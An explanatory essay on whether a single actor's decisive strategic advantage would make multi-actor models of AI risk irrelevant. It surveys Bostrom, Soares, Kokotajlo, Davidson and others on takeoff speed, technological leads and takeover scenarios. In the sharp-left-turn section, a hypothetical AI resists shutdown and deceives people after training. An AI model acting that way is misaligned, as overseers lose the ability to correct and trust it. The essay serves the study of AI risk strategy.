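# Does a decisive strategic advantage make system-level modeling of AI risk irrelevant?

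## What are a decisive strategic advantage and a system-level model?

Researchers who study the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how many actors will matter. Some expect one AI system, company or state to gain enough of a lead to dominate everyone else. Others expect many AI systems, firms and governments to hold power at the same time, and they use models from economics, ecology and epidemiology to study how these actors affect one another. If one actor is about to dominate, those models may have little left to explain. Whether that follows depends a good deal on what "decisive strategic advantage" and "system-level model" mean.

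### The ability to dominate

*Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014), defines a "decisive strategic advantage" as technological and other advantages large enough to let their holder achieve complete world domination. The holder must be able to overcome all its rivals together, so a company with the best product does not qualify, and neither does an army that would win most of its wars.

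Bostrom mostly writes of "projects", meaning any effort to build very capable AI, from a secret state program to a small private team. The holder of a decisive strategic advantage could therefore be a state, a company or the AI itself. Bostrom argues that a project that controlled the first superintelligence would probably have such an advantage, but that the power would lie most directly in the system, which might turn on its makers as well as on everyone else. The people who build a technology also don't always control it. The Manhattan Project, which produced the first atomic bombs, employed about 130,000 people at its peak, but the American government decided what to do with the bombs.

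An AI can be highly capable without holding a decisive strategic advantage. In *Superintelligence 7*, notes for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, Katja Grace (2014) points out that the copies of one AI program could together outdo the rest of humanity and still give nobody a decisive advantage, because different owners might direct different copies. She adds that new technologies usually end up with many owners.

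Having the advantage is also different from using it. Bostrom's example is the United States from 1945 to 1949, when it was the only country with nuclear weapons and may have had a decisive military advantage, or been in a position to get one. Bertrand Russell, John von Neumann and others advocated launching or threatening a first strike to keep the Soviet Union from building a bomb. The government instead proposed the Baruch plan in 1946, which would have put nuclear technology under an international agency. Stalin rejected the plan, and the United States lost its monopoly.

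People who hold a decisive strategic advantage might not use it to take over the world. States seldom gamble all their territory on a small chance of gaining much more. Leaders observe moral limits and distrust their own forecasts, and members of a group that seizes power have to fear that a smaller group among them will then seize it from the rest. World conquest by nuclear war would also have brought almost unthinkable losses. Bostrom expects these considerations to restrain a superintelligent AI less. It might always value having more, it would have no fellow conspirators to fear if it were a single unified agent, and with a large enough technological lead it could disarm its rivals with little loss.

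The essay *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* instead builds willingness into the definition. An actor has the advantage only if it can, alone, stop all others from developing stronger technology than its own while it continues to advance, and if it might plausibly be willing to do so. A weapon that would kill 99 percent of humanity could then give the advantage to a terrorist group but not to a democracy. This definition is sensible for ranking threats, but Bostrom's separation of ability from willingness is better for deciding whether models of many actors still matter, because a world in which one actor could dominate but holds back still has many actors. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2018) even considers a policy of favoring paths that give some actor a decisive strategic advantage to hold in reserve, for use only if a failure of global coordination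 threatens humanity's survival.

### One power or several

If a holder uses the advantage to suppress its competitors, the result may be a "singleton". Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy and has effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxes and the division of territory.

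A singleton could be a dictator or a machine, but it could also be a democratic world republic. Even a moral code that everyone had adopted and enforced on one another would qualify, provided it produced coordinated action across the whole world. A singleton may contain many independent agents who pursue quite different goals, as a liberal state does now, and it might even encourage variety on purpose. On Bostrom's account, all singletons can solve global coordination problems, such as ending an arms race that no participant can safely leave on its own.

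A decisive strategic advantage is one way a singleton could form. States could also create a singleton gradually by treaty, even if none of them was ever able to conquer the rest.

The looser terms "unipolar" and "multipolar" describe how power is distributed. An outcome is unipolar if one actor holds dominant power and multipolar if several comparably powerful actors coexist. Bostrom and colleagues describe several dangers of multipolar worlds. Developers racing to be first may cut back on safety research, and countries that protect digital workers from mistreatment may lose business to countries that do not, even if nobody wants either result.

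### How fast, and by what mechanism

"Takeoff" is the transition from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI. For Bostrom, it begins when a machine matches an ordinary adult in general reasoning and ends at "strong superintelligence", a level vastly beyond the combined intellect of present-day humanity. He distinguishes three speeds of takeoff by how long it takes. The duration limits what people can do in response and affects how many projects are likely to go through takeoff at the same time.

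| Takeoff | Duration | What people have time to do | Several projects at once? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Minutes, hours or days | Almost nothing beyond carrying out plans made earlier | Highly unlikely |
| Moderate | Months or years | Apply existing institutions, with little time to build new ones | Could go either way |
| Slow | Decades or centuries | Try different policies in turn, train experts, negotiate treaties | Highly likely |

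Bostrom thought a slow takeoff improbable. Later writers have kept the same terms but defined them differently, which causes a lot of confusion. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* describes progress in today's language models as leading to a "slow takeoff" that lasts months to years, which Bostrom would call moderate. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, measures slowness by the growth of the world economy. Two people who both predict a slow takeoff may therefore disagree by a century about how long it will take.

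An intelligence explosion is one mechanism that could drive a takeoff: a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the research that improves AI. The statistician I. J. Good described it in 1965. A machine better than people at designing machines could design a better one still, and so on until people were far behind. Bostrom puts the idea in a rough formula:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

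Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At first the effort comes from human engineers. After a point Bostrom calls the crossover, most of it comes from the system itself. Suppose effort then grows in proportion to the system's intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially, and if recalcitrance falls, it grows faster than that. But if recalcitrance rises as fast as intelligence does, the two cancel out and intelligence grows at a steady rate instead of exploding.

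A great deal therefore depends on how recalcitrance behaves, which the formula doesn't specify. In *Taking Superintelligence Seriously*, a review of the book, Brundage reports one reason for doubt. Grace looked for evidence that technologies improve much faster with more funding, her stand-in for effort, and found surprisingly little.

### What a system-level model does

In a system-level model, the outcome comes from the interaction of many actors or parts, so nobody could predict it by studying any one of them alone. The modeler supplies the actors, a rule for how each responds to the others, a map of who affects whom, and a starting state, often with some shock added. The output is how the whole system changes over time, such as how many firms fail, which strategy becomes common, or whether prices settle or keep swinging. If chance plays a part, the modeler runs the model many times to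 get a range of outcomes. Often the most useful result comes from changing one input, holding the others fixed, and comparing the outcomes.

Four families of such models come up most often in this debate.

In an agent-based model, a computer simulates many individuals who each follow rules, and the modeler studies the pattern they form together. In a standard example, the economist Thomas Schelling's model of neighborhoods, households that object only to being a small local minority keep moving until the town is segregated, although none of them wanted that.

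A network cascade model consists of nodes, such as banks or power stations, and the links between them. Each node has a threshold, the amount of failure among its neighbors that will make it fail too. The modeler makes a few nodes fail and measures how far the failure spreads.

Evolutionary game models describe populations in which strategies with above-average payoffs become more common. In the textbook case, "hawks" fight over a prize worth V and "doves" back down. Losing a fight lowers the payoff by C, which is greater than V. The population settles at a share of V/C hawks from any starting mix of the two.

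Feedback models, also called stock-and-flow models, track quantities (the stocks) and the rates at which those quantities rise and fall (the flows), rather than individuals. A feedback loop arises when a stock affects its own flow, as when the number of infected people in an epidemic affects the rate of new infections. Bostrom's formula for intelligence is a feedback model with one stock and one loop.

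### A cascade worked by hand

Six firms, A to F, sell parts to one another. Each firm buys from two of the others and sells to two of the others. A firm fails when both its suppliers have failed. A fire closes A and B for good. The table shows two ways the firms might have arranged their purchases before the fire.

| Firm | Suppliers in the spread-out wiring | Suppliers in the ring wiring |
|---|---|---|
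| A | C and D | E and F |
| B | E and F | F and A |
| C | A and E | A and B |
| D | A and F | B and C |
| E | B and C | C and D |
| F | B and D | D and E |

In the spread-out wiring, C and D have each lost only supplier A, and E and F have each lost only supplier B. No remaining firm has lost two suppliers, so no more fail, and four of the six firms keep operating.

In the ring, the fire closed A and B, and C bought from both, so C fails. D then fails because it bought from B and C, E fails because it bought from C and D, and F fails because it bought from D and E, which leaves all six firms closed.

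Inspecting the firms one at a time would not distinguish the two arrangements, because each firm has the same number of suppliers, the same number of customers and the same breaking point in both. It is also no easier to start a spreading failure in the ring. A fire might close any of fifteen pairs of firms, and in both arrangements exactly six of those pairs bring down at least one more firm. But when a failure does spread, it always stops at three firms in the spread-out arrangement and always reaches all six in the ring.

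How the firms are linked does not always matter, though. If a firm failed after losing one supplier, the fire would close all six firms under either arrangement. A modeler who guesses the wrong threshold can therefore get the wrong answer, and in real supply networks both the thresholds and the links are hard to observe.

### Two different questions

Someone who expects a decisive strategic advantage asks what a single powerful agent wants and whether anyone can shape or restrain it. After the chapters on takeoff, much of Bostrom's book deals with the goals a superintelligence might have and methods of controlling it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research group Forethought, describes and disputes a common, starker version of this outlook, in which relations among many actors hardly matter and everything depends on alignment, the task of giving AI the goals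 its makers intend. In this version, people permanently lose power if alignment fails, and can use the AI to solve their other problems if it succeeds.

A system-level model describes what happens when many agents interact. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, for example, has analyzed AI risk this way, as smaller harms that build on one another. Knowing what each agent wants isn't enough to predict the outcome. All six firms in the example want to stay in business, but in the ring, four firms that the fire never touched go under.

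## How does the argument for irrelevance run, and who makes it?

Hardly anyone has published the case against system-level models as a complete argument. It turns up in asides, in what writers leave out, and in accounts by people who reject it, so a reader has to put it together. A fair version has three premises:

1. One actor will soon gain a decisive strategic advantage.
2. From then on, the outcome depends only on what that actor wants.
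3. Until then, interaction among the many actors changes neither who wins nor what the winner wants.

If all three are true, the dynamics of networks and populations do not affect the outcome, so modeling them does not help explain it.

The argument is that once one actor becomes able to dominate, only one set of goals matters, and that the competition, trade and agreements among many actors before then don't affect the outcome. However, if rivalry before that point could decide which country's AI comes out ahead, or push the winning developers to skip safety tests, a model of the rivalry would be relevant to the outcome.

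"The outcome" also has to mean the long-run fate of the world, because a chain of bank failures next year would hurt people even if an AI took over the year after. Someone who makes this argument must hold either that such harm is tiny compared with what follows, or that dominance will arrive too early for much else to happen, which is why the word "soon" matters in the first premise.

The best reason to believe that a dominant actor's goals would determine everything comes from work on competition. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi uses "evolutionary future" to mean a world that competition pushes in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. His historical example is the spread of farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but they could feed more people from the same land, so they tended to win fights over territory. A world government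 could stop this kind of process by banning practices that give their users a military or economic edge. Its leaders' choices would then replace competitive pressure, and an evolutionary game model would have much less to describe.

But a government that can overrule every competitor need not do so, and if it tolerated markets and factions, there would still be plenty of interaction. Defenders of the argument can reply that this interaction would continue only with the government's permission.

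### Where the argument appears

*AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) comes closest to setting out the whole argument. In the essay, "monotheism" means a future in which a single AI controls everything, and "polytheism" means a long period in which many AIs of roughly equal power coexist. According to the essay, writers in the older alignment literature almost always assumed that the first very capable AI would end up in complete control, and hence that "all that matters is making sure that the singleton is aligned".

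According to the essay, game theory also suits a future with a handful of rival AIs, while the large-population tools of economics and evolution suit one with a great many. Much recent writing about the economics of advanced AI assumes polytheism, often implicitly, because wealth and capital lose their usual meaning if people own things only "at the whim of the Singleton". *The Polarity Problem*, a draft paper from a philosophy fellowship at the Center for AI Safety, draws a similar contrast between unipolar and multipolar outcomes. In both works, AIs interact with each other only in the multipolar future.

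Neither contrast is a defense of the argument, though. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* leans weakly against the idea of very rapid self-improvement, which many singleton scenarios depend on, and it describes monotheism mainly as an assumption other people make.

The economist Robin Hanson, a critic of the argument, also states it clearly in *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now*, a 2017 post on his blog, Overcoming Bias. "Foom" is slang for a local intelligence explosion, in which one small system becomes more powerful than the rest of the world put together within hours to months. Hanson notes that firms, cities and nations are more powerful than most individuals, and in a sense smarter, yet law, competition, social norms and politics, through which many actors restrain one another, keep them mostly under control. He concedes that if foom can happen, these restraints might fail, and safety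 would then depend more on whether the exploding system had a safe design at the start.

Hanson thinks foom is unlikely and draws the opposite practical conclusion, that society has much less reason to work on AI risk now. So he largely accepts that sudden dominance would justify focusing on one system's design, but doubts it will happen. He also complains that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* "basically just assumes the scenario". That is harsh on a book with chapters about the speed of takeoff, but reasonable for a good deal of later writing.

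### The sharp left turn

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the alignment problem, has gone furthest in applying this kind of reasoning to particular proposals. His replies depend on an idea he calls the "sharp left turn", which he set out in June 2022 in *A central AI alignment problem*.

Soares expects that one team's AI will begin to work well far outside the situations it met in training, and will master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology until it "more-or-less singlehandedly threatens the entire world". In this view, its good behavior will not carry over to new situations as well as its abilities do. Soares compares this with human evolution. Natural selection favored apes that left more descendants, which produced hunger and sexual desire, not an explicit wish to reproduce. When their descendants became clever enough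 to understand reproduction, they invented condoms, which let them have sex without having children.

Soares explains the difference by comparing capabilities to a well that learning systems slide into. Many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately, so capable systems tend to end up with similar skills, but nothing comparable pulls their goals toward the ones their makers intended. He imagines a company that trains an AI in video games to follow instructions in English, let certain characters remove it from the game, and refrain from strip-mining the landscape. The training works, and the company concludes that alignment is easy. After the turn, the AI keeps its skills but tries to avoid being shut down and deceives people where that helps.

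The sharp left turn does not require an intelligence explosion. Humans outstripped other animals without being able to redesign their own brains, and Soares thinks an AI could do the equivalent. The sharp left turn is therefore a separate argument for the claim that one actor will soon dominate. It also lends some support to the claim that earlier events don't shape what the winner wants, since most goals that developers, regulators or competitors instilled before the turn would not survive it.

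Soares reports an obvious objection, that before a small team's AI could threaten everyone, a state or another larger organization would surely have a slightly weaker one and could use it to stop any single AI from taking control of the future. He answers with evolution again. Natural selection worked continuously, yet humans with machines broke sharply from everything before them on measures such as airspeed, altitude and cargo capacity. The people he argues with reply that natural selection is not an intelligent optimizer, or that culture gave humans their lead and AI will arrive in a world that already has culture. Soares declines to pursue this in that post. Quintin Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, rejects the analogy altogether. In Pope's account of the argument, evolution built human learning, which then improved far faster than evolution could, and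 AI training will likewise create something inside the AI that gains abilities faster than training can add them.

The objection about a slightly weaker rival is important here because it makes the outcome depend on how several AIs and their owners respond to one another. An analogy with a single species is weak support for dismissing the objection.

### What Soares wrote about Drexler and Critch

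Later in 2022, Soares went through other researchers' plans one at a time in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, mostly as short dialogues. Two of the plans concern many actors or many systems.

The engineer Eric Drexler proposes that people build advanced AI as many bounded services instead of one general agent. Soares argues that either the separate services will miss whatever makes intelligence powerful, and so won't matter, or one of them will contain enough general intelligence to raise the whole alignment problem by itself. When a colleague asked about a related idea of Drexler's, a restricted language in which the separate components could communicate, Soares replied that "the non-siloed systems are going to start snowballing and end the world" before people could use the restricted ones to save it. His reply is close to the premise that one actor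 will soon dominate. On this view, even a population of bounded services as orderly as Drexler hopes would lose to the first unrestricted system anyone built.

In the imagined dialogue with Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, Critch suggests persuading the leading AI teams not to race or cut corners on safety, then global coordination or regulation by a major state. Soares answers that the chance of agreement among the teams passed around 2015. Even a successful alliance would have to end the danger "before the people outside your alliance end the world", and its leaders would have to tell good plans from bad ones. He thinks global coordination is out of reach at present, and adds that officials can't recognize real solutions and that building an unaligned AI gets cheaper every year.

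Soares does not go as far as calling interaction irrelevant. He says that an alliance would help and relieve time pressure, he endorses attempts to form one, and he counts good enough global coordination as a way to win. But he denies that it can replace the technical work of directing an AI's goals. His doubts also rest on claims about many actors. Outsiders who undercut an alliance while their costs fall are a standard problem in the study of cooperation, and a modeler could ask how large the alliance must be, or how fast costs must fall, before it stops being worth joining.

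Soares warns that the people in most of these dialogues are imaginary versions of the real ones, that he has probably misunderstood some proposals, and that he did not check the text with most of the researchers. The dialogues are therefore good evidence of Soares's views but poor evidence of what Drexler or Critch would say. He also does not discuss network or population models. A reader can infer that he would rank them low, because he gives low marks to plans that go around the central technical problem.

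### "It doesn't matter who 'wins'"

Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, later wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead*, part of the book's online supplement, they reject the idea that responsible developers should race to stay in front. "It doesn't matter who 'wins' the race", they write, because nobody knows how to give an AI the goals its operators intend. They argue that AI developers have nothing comparable to the well-understood kind of machine and the safety manual that the operators at Chernobyl had, even though those operators neglected the manual.

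On this account, competition might well change who finishes first, but every possible winner would build AIs with unintended goals, so this would not affect anyone's survival. Defending the third premise this way is easier than showing that competition has no effects, but it works only if alignment is nearly hopeless for every developer. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* describes a less pessimistic singleton view, in which some teams could align their AI and others could not. In that case, it matters very much who wins and how much safety work the teams give up to stay ahead, so a model of the race becomes useful again.

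Yudkowsky and Soares's conclusion also doesn't depend on one dominant AI. They would expect people to die even if several developers each built a superintelligence with unintended goals. They think governments could stop the race to build superintelligence, perhaps without great difficulty, and that the main obstacle is that world leaders don't yet see the danger. Whether leaders come to see it, and whether each will stop if others do, depends on many actors.

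The philosopher Toby Ord seems to offer a different kind of support. In *The Precipice* (2020), a book about risks to humanity's whole future, he describes a catastrophe as "a single decisive event" rather than a combination of events that is bad in total. Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, treats this as a clear example of the decisive hypothesis, her term for the view that AI threatens humanity through abrupt, large-scale events. She proposes an accumulative hypothesis, in which smaller harms build on one another until a modest shock sets off an irrecoverable collapse. If catastrophe comes only in the decisive form, there is little reason to study how smaller failures spread.

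But Ord uses "decisive" for the moment at which humanity loses its long-term potential, however many actors cause it, whereas Bostrom's "decisive strategic advantage" refers to one actor's power over all the others. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, written for the research group Convergence Analysis, collects passages in which Ord also counts slower cases. Climate change could lock in a disaster long before it arrived, and a civilization that permanently gave up technological progress would qualify without looking like a catastrophe. Ord also has a category, summarized in the EA Forum's entry on dystopia, for a permanent bad world that none of its inhabitants want. Interaction among actors is an obvious way to arrive at such a world. Because a cascade can also have a point of no return, Ord's definition supports the argument for irrelevance less than his wording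 suggests.

### Irrelevant, or only less important?

Much of the disagreement comes from running two claims together. The strong version of the argument is that system-level work is worth practically nothing. The weak version is that it deserves less attention than work on the goals of individual AI systems. Most of the writers above support something nearer to the weak version, and a simple formula shows how far apart the two are:

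V = (1 − p) × M + p × D

Here p is the chance that some actor gains a decisive strategic advantage early. M is the value of system-level work if nobody does, D is its value if somebody does, and V is its expected value. In the table, M is 100, and all the numbers are illustrative.

| Chance of an early decisive advantage (p) | V if D = 0 | V if D = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | 60 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 28 |
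| 0.99 | 1 | 20.8 |

Someone who gives early dominance an even chance, and thinks it would make system-level work worthless, still gets a value of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50 for that work, half its full value. The value falls to 1 only if they are 99 percent sure of early dominance. If the work keeps at least a fifth of its value when one actor dominates, V is never below 20, however sure they are.

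So for someone who takes early dominance seriously, the strong version needs D near 0 and either p near 1 or M near 0. A low M would mean that system-level models are of little use even among many comparable actors, perhaps because nobody can measure the links and thresholds they use. That may be a good criticism of the models, but it doesn't depend on anyone gaining a decisive strategic advantage.

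A value of p near 1 requires unusual confidence. An actor would have to build a sufficiently capable AI, widen its lead faster than rivals could close it, and turn the lead into power over them before they caught up. If each step had an 80 percent chance given the steps before it, p would be about 51 percent. For p to reach 99 percent, each step would need a chance of about 99.7 percent. This isn't an estimate, because other routes to dominance would raise p, but it shows how quickly moderate doubts about each step lower it. Assadi uses similar arithmetic on the opposite question and finds that ruling out a future driven by competition also requires a specific set of very confident beliefs.

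The weak version needs a much lower probability, p, of an early decisive advantage. Suppose, again only for illustration, that work on aligning individual systems is worth 60 without such an advantage and 100 with one, while system-level work is worth 100 without one and 0 with one. The two are equally valuable when p is about 0.29. Anyone who puts p at one in three should then prefer the alignment work, even though the system-level work keeps two thirds of its expected value. Soares's complaint about his field has roughly this form. He thinks it good that some people try to get around the hard technical problem, but objects that hardly anybody is working on the problem itself.

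An essay by Owen Cotton-Barratt and Ord for the Global Priorities Project adds another reason to favor the weak version. They point out that a slow takeoff would give society time to notice the danger, and that society might then do hundreds of times as much safety work as had been done before. Extra technical research today would therefore add most if takeoff is fast. By the same reasoning, M could be lower than it looks for system-level work done now. If power stays spread out for years, later researchers could do much of that work with better information.

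They also warn that although it may be reasonable to assume a fast takeoff when choosing technical safety research, it is a mistake to assume one when choosing an overall strategy, because the strategy may change how likely a fast takeoff is. In the formula, p would then depend partly on what people do, and V would leave out the value of changing p. Suppose system-level research helped governments lower p from 0.90 to 0.89, and a world without early dominance were better by 1,000 on the same scale. The gain would be 10, as much as everything else the research achieves when p is 0.9 and D is 0.

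The size and even the sign of that gain are open to dispute. Cotton-Barratt and Ord prefer a slow takeoff, partly because it leaves more time for safety work, but they don't think it's clear that multipolar outcomes are better overall. If multipolar outcomes are worse, governments would want to raise p, and to do so they would need to understand the same competition among states and companies.

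## When does a technological lead grow into dominance?

Whether one actor will soon be able to dominate everyone else depends largely on whether early leads grow or shrink. In most industries, rivals copy the front-runner and its lead shrinks. A lead can end in dominance only if the front-runner pulls away faster than the others catch up. Several writers have modeled this contest, and most of their models are simple enough to check by hand.

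### A thirty-year lead, speeded up

Paul Christiano expects the arrival of advanced AI to resemble the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times as fast. Many people conclude from this kind of forecast that nobody will get far enough ahead to dominate, because many projects would advance together while trade and theft spread each discovery. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo accepted Christiano's forecast but put the chance at 30 percent or more that a single project or AI would still become able to take over.

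Kokotajlo starts from military history, rating countries at war on the Elo scale used in chess, where a 400-point lead means winning about 90 percent of the time. He guesses that Germany in 1939 stood about 400 points above the entire world of 1910. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and were themselves obsolete a decade or so later. If airplanes built 30 years apart fought, the newer ones would stop winning only when they ran out of ammunition. Kokotajlo, who says he is not a historian, concludes that a great power 30 years ahead of all the others could have conquered the world. No country ever got that far ahead, and the leading few kept one another in check.

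If progress runs 10 times as fast during takeoff, three years should bring as much change as those 30 did, and if it runs 100 times as fast, about four months should. On this reasoning, a lead of about four months to three years would be enough for dominance.

In Kokotajlo's model, a project can pull ahead of the rest of the world without inventing more than the rest of the world combined. Projects discover ideas and choose whether to publish them, and each project can use every published idea plus its own secrets. Suppose, for illustration, that the leader finds 10 ideas a year and hides them, while nine rivals together find 90 and publish them all. The leader gains 100 ideas a year and each rival gains 90, so the leader's advantage over every rival grows even though it makes only a tenth of the discoveries. In Kokotajlo's own version the rivals hoard ideas too, and the gap still widens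 as long as the leader hoards a little faster than the runner-up.

A leader can hoard technology only if it can keep it secret. Britain tried to stop its early industrial technology from leaving the country, but spies and entrepreneurs carried blueprints and expertise abroad. Kokotajlo thinks an AI project would leak less than an entire economy. He also expects leaks and spying to speed up only a little during takeoff, since the people and institutions involved would still be human. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still built its first bomb four years after the United States. A leader also wouldn't have to sell its inventions to survive, because investors and parent companies have already covered years of losses at firms such as DeepMind.

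Kokotajlo imagines the leading companies "going quiet" early in takeoff. The front-runner begins a year ahead, and spying, sales and leaks narrow its lead to six months. He equates those six months with 15 to 150 years of industrial-era progress, but his own assumption that progress would be 10 to 100 times faster than in that era gives only 5 to 50 years. Only the upper part of that range reaches 30 years.

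Rivals might also band together and share their research. Kokotajlo expects that to be harder than running a trade embargo, because AI progress depends on a few talented people talking face to face. He adds that a successful coalition could count as another project with a decisive advantage. That may save his claim about a single project, but it doesn't justify ignoring how actors interact, because the coalition's actions would depend on bargaining among its members.

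### Ideas or years?

In January 2021, Kokotajlo withdrew his main argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage) because he had mixed up two ways of measuring a lead. An idea lead is the number of discoveries a rival lacks, and a clock-time lead is how long the rival would need to catch up. When everyone's research speeds up tenfold, a rival can make the missing discoveries in a tenth of the time, so the clock-time lead shrinks even if no secrets leak.

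He compares two identical cars that enter a highway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car still passes every point three seconds after the first. This represents a world where each project relies on its own discoveries. If 90 percent of the leader's new ideas come from public research, it is as if a strong wind were also pushing both cars equally. The distance between them then grows slightly, while the gap in seconds shrinks greatly.

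Suppose, for illustration, that the world found 50 ideas a year in the industrial era. A 30-year lead then amounted to 1,500 ideas, and a company three years ahead has 150 secret ideas. If the pace rises to 500 ideas a year, the rest of the world can find 150 ideas in under four months. To stay three years ahead, the company must increase its secret ideas from 150 to 1,500, as many as made up a 30-year lead at the old pace. This is why Kokotajlo calls keeping a three-year lead through a takeoff almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century.

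Suppose the leader starts level with its rivals, makes a fixed share of all new ideas and hides every one, while the rivals keep nothing secret. It would then take the leader 1,500 ÷ (share × ideas per year) years to collect 1,500 secrets.

| Leader's share of new ideas | Years needed at 500 ideas a year | Years needed at 5,000 ideas a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 3 |
| 30% | 10 | 1 |
| 50% | 6 | 0.6 |

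A leader with a tenth of the discoveries needs 30 years at the slower pace, far longer than the few years most people have in mind for a takeoff. At the faster pace, it needs three. Hoarding might therefore work at the top of Christiano's range of 10 to 100 times, but it is hopeless at the bottom.

Whether a lead amounts to dominance can also depend on how the lead is measured. If military superiority comes from the number of ideas built into the weapons, as in the comparison of 1939 with 1910, then a lead of 1,500 ideas is enough at any pace of discovery. When the world finds 5,000 ideas a year, a leader that makes a tenth of the discoveries and keeps them secret builds that lead in three years. But superiority may instead depend on how long the rivals remain behind, because factories and armies take time to build however good the designs are. The rivals find 4,500 ideas a year among them,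 so they could match the 1,500 secrets in four months. By this measure, the leader gains only one year of lead for every nine years of hoarding, and a faster pace of discovery doesn't help, because it speeds up the rivals just as much.

A reader asked Kokotajlo whether the ability to dominate depends on the lead in ideas. He answered "maybe" and admitted that a model built on ideas would probably be better than his own.

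The leader would also have to keep its ideas secret for as long as the hoarding takes. If rivals discover or steal each idea one year after the leader finds it, the leader never holds more than one year's worth of secrets. At the faster pace, a leader that makes 10 percent of discoveries would hold at most 500 secret ideas, a third of what it needs. However, a bigger stock of ideas should make the leader's own research more productive, so its share of discoveries might rise as it hoards. The arithmetic above leaves this out.

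Kokotajlo still thought that a short lead would be enough for dominance if someone could hold it, and that a company with about 30 percent of the relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably get a decisive advantage. He reported that Christiano thought a major country, but not a company, could plausibly pull far enough ahead to win a war easily. Kokotajlo himself pictured a company taking over a government through lobbying and intrigue, with AI systems probably controlling the company by then.

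Even a lead measured in time can mean how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level, or how long the follower would need to catch up if the leader stopped. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models a follower that advances partly by its own research and partly by absorbing the leader's discoveries. Each month it absorbs a fixed fraction of the remaining gap, about 11 percent in the example, so it gains less from absorption as it gets closer. The follower starts six months behind by the first measure and gets 81 percent of its initial progress from absorption. If the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, because it has less and less left to copy. A follower with as much computing power as the leader does more research of its own and needs only 4.4 months.

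Those figures come from an illustrative scenario, not from measurements of any country. But they show why a rival that relies on copying can stay close behind a leader without being about to overtake it. Gan also finds that if both countries pause for two years while computing power keeps growing, the catch-up time falls from 12 months to 5.7, even though the capability gap stays the same. Kokotajlo had overlooked this effect.

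### Outgrowing everyone else

The leading country in AI might be able to reach a decisive strategic advantage through economic growth, without attacking anyone or breaking international norms. Tom Davidson considers this possibility in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). He calls the essay speculative and holds its conclusions tentatively.

Economies today grow roughly exponentially, so two that grow at the same rate keep the same relative size. If the American economy is eight times the size of the British one and both grow at 3 percent a year, it will still be eight times as large in a century. Davidson expects this to change with artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do essentially all the work people do. A country could then turn output into more AI and robot labor, which would produce still more output. Growth would speed up as the economy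 grew. He notes that most economists do not expect AGI to accelerate growth so much.

In his illustration, an economy that starts at size Y₀ reaches this size after t years, where k is a constant:

Y(t) = Y₀ ÷ (1 − k × Y₀ × t)

When an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size, the larger economy always grows faster. Suppose the leader is 50 percent larger and growth is 3 percent a year. The follower will reach the leader's present size in about 14 years. If both move along the same accelerating path, the follower stays 14 years behind. But once economies double every two years, 14 years is seven doublings, which makes the leader 128 times as large, with more than 99 percent of the two countries' combined output.

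Like Kokotajlo's two cars, the countries stay the same number of years apart while the gap between their outputs grows enormously. The lead in years stays constant only because each country's growth depends on its own output alone, which is no longer true if the countries trade or copy each other.

Countries that trade with each other grow together. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if it tried to grow alone, the other three quarters could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest. Davidson thinks the United States could reach that share. Britain's share of world output rose about eightfold between 1500 and 1900, and if American output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, the present ratio of 1 to 3 would become 8 to 3, or about 73 percent of the total. The comparison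 is loose, since Britain took four centuries and acquired an empire in that time. On Davidson's figures, a bloc of the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia would already produce slightly more than half of world output.

No country can make everything it needs, and producing advanced computer chips takes specialized firms in several countries. Cutting off trade might temporarily reduce everyone's output to a third of its previous level. Davidson thinks a leading country might accept that loss if its economy would soon double every year or faster, or might avoid most of it by withdrawing from trade gradually.

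He also considers whether a winning bloc would split. If 51 people out of 100 join forces to outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25, and people who foresaw this might refuse to join. He doubts that the prospect of a split would stop a single country, whose government could prevent a breakaway, or a bloc with a shared ideology.

Resources beyond Earth could make a temporary lead permanent. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth. A country with 90 percent of world output might claim 90 percent of the solar system's energy while it was ahead, and its rivals could not undo that later by copying its technology. Davidson is unsure whether a country with, say, 60 percent of output could claim much more than 60 percent of these resources. If it couldn't, the race into space would make existing shares permanent without creating dominance.

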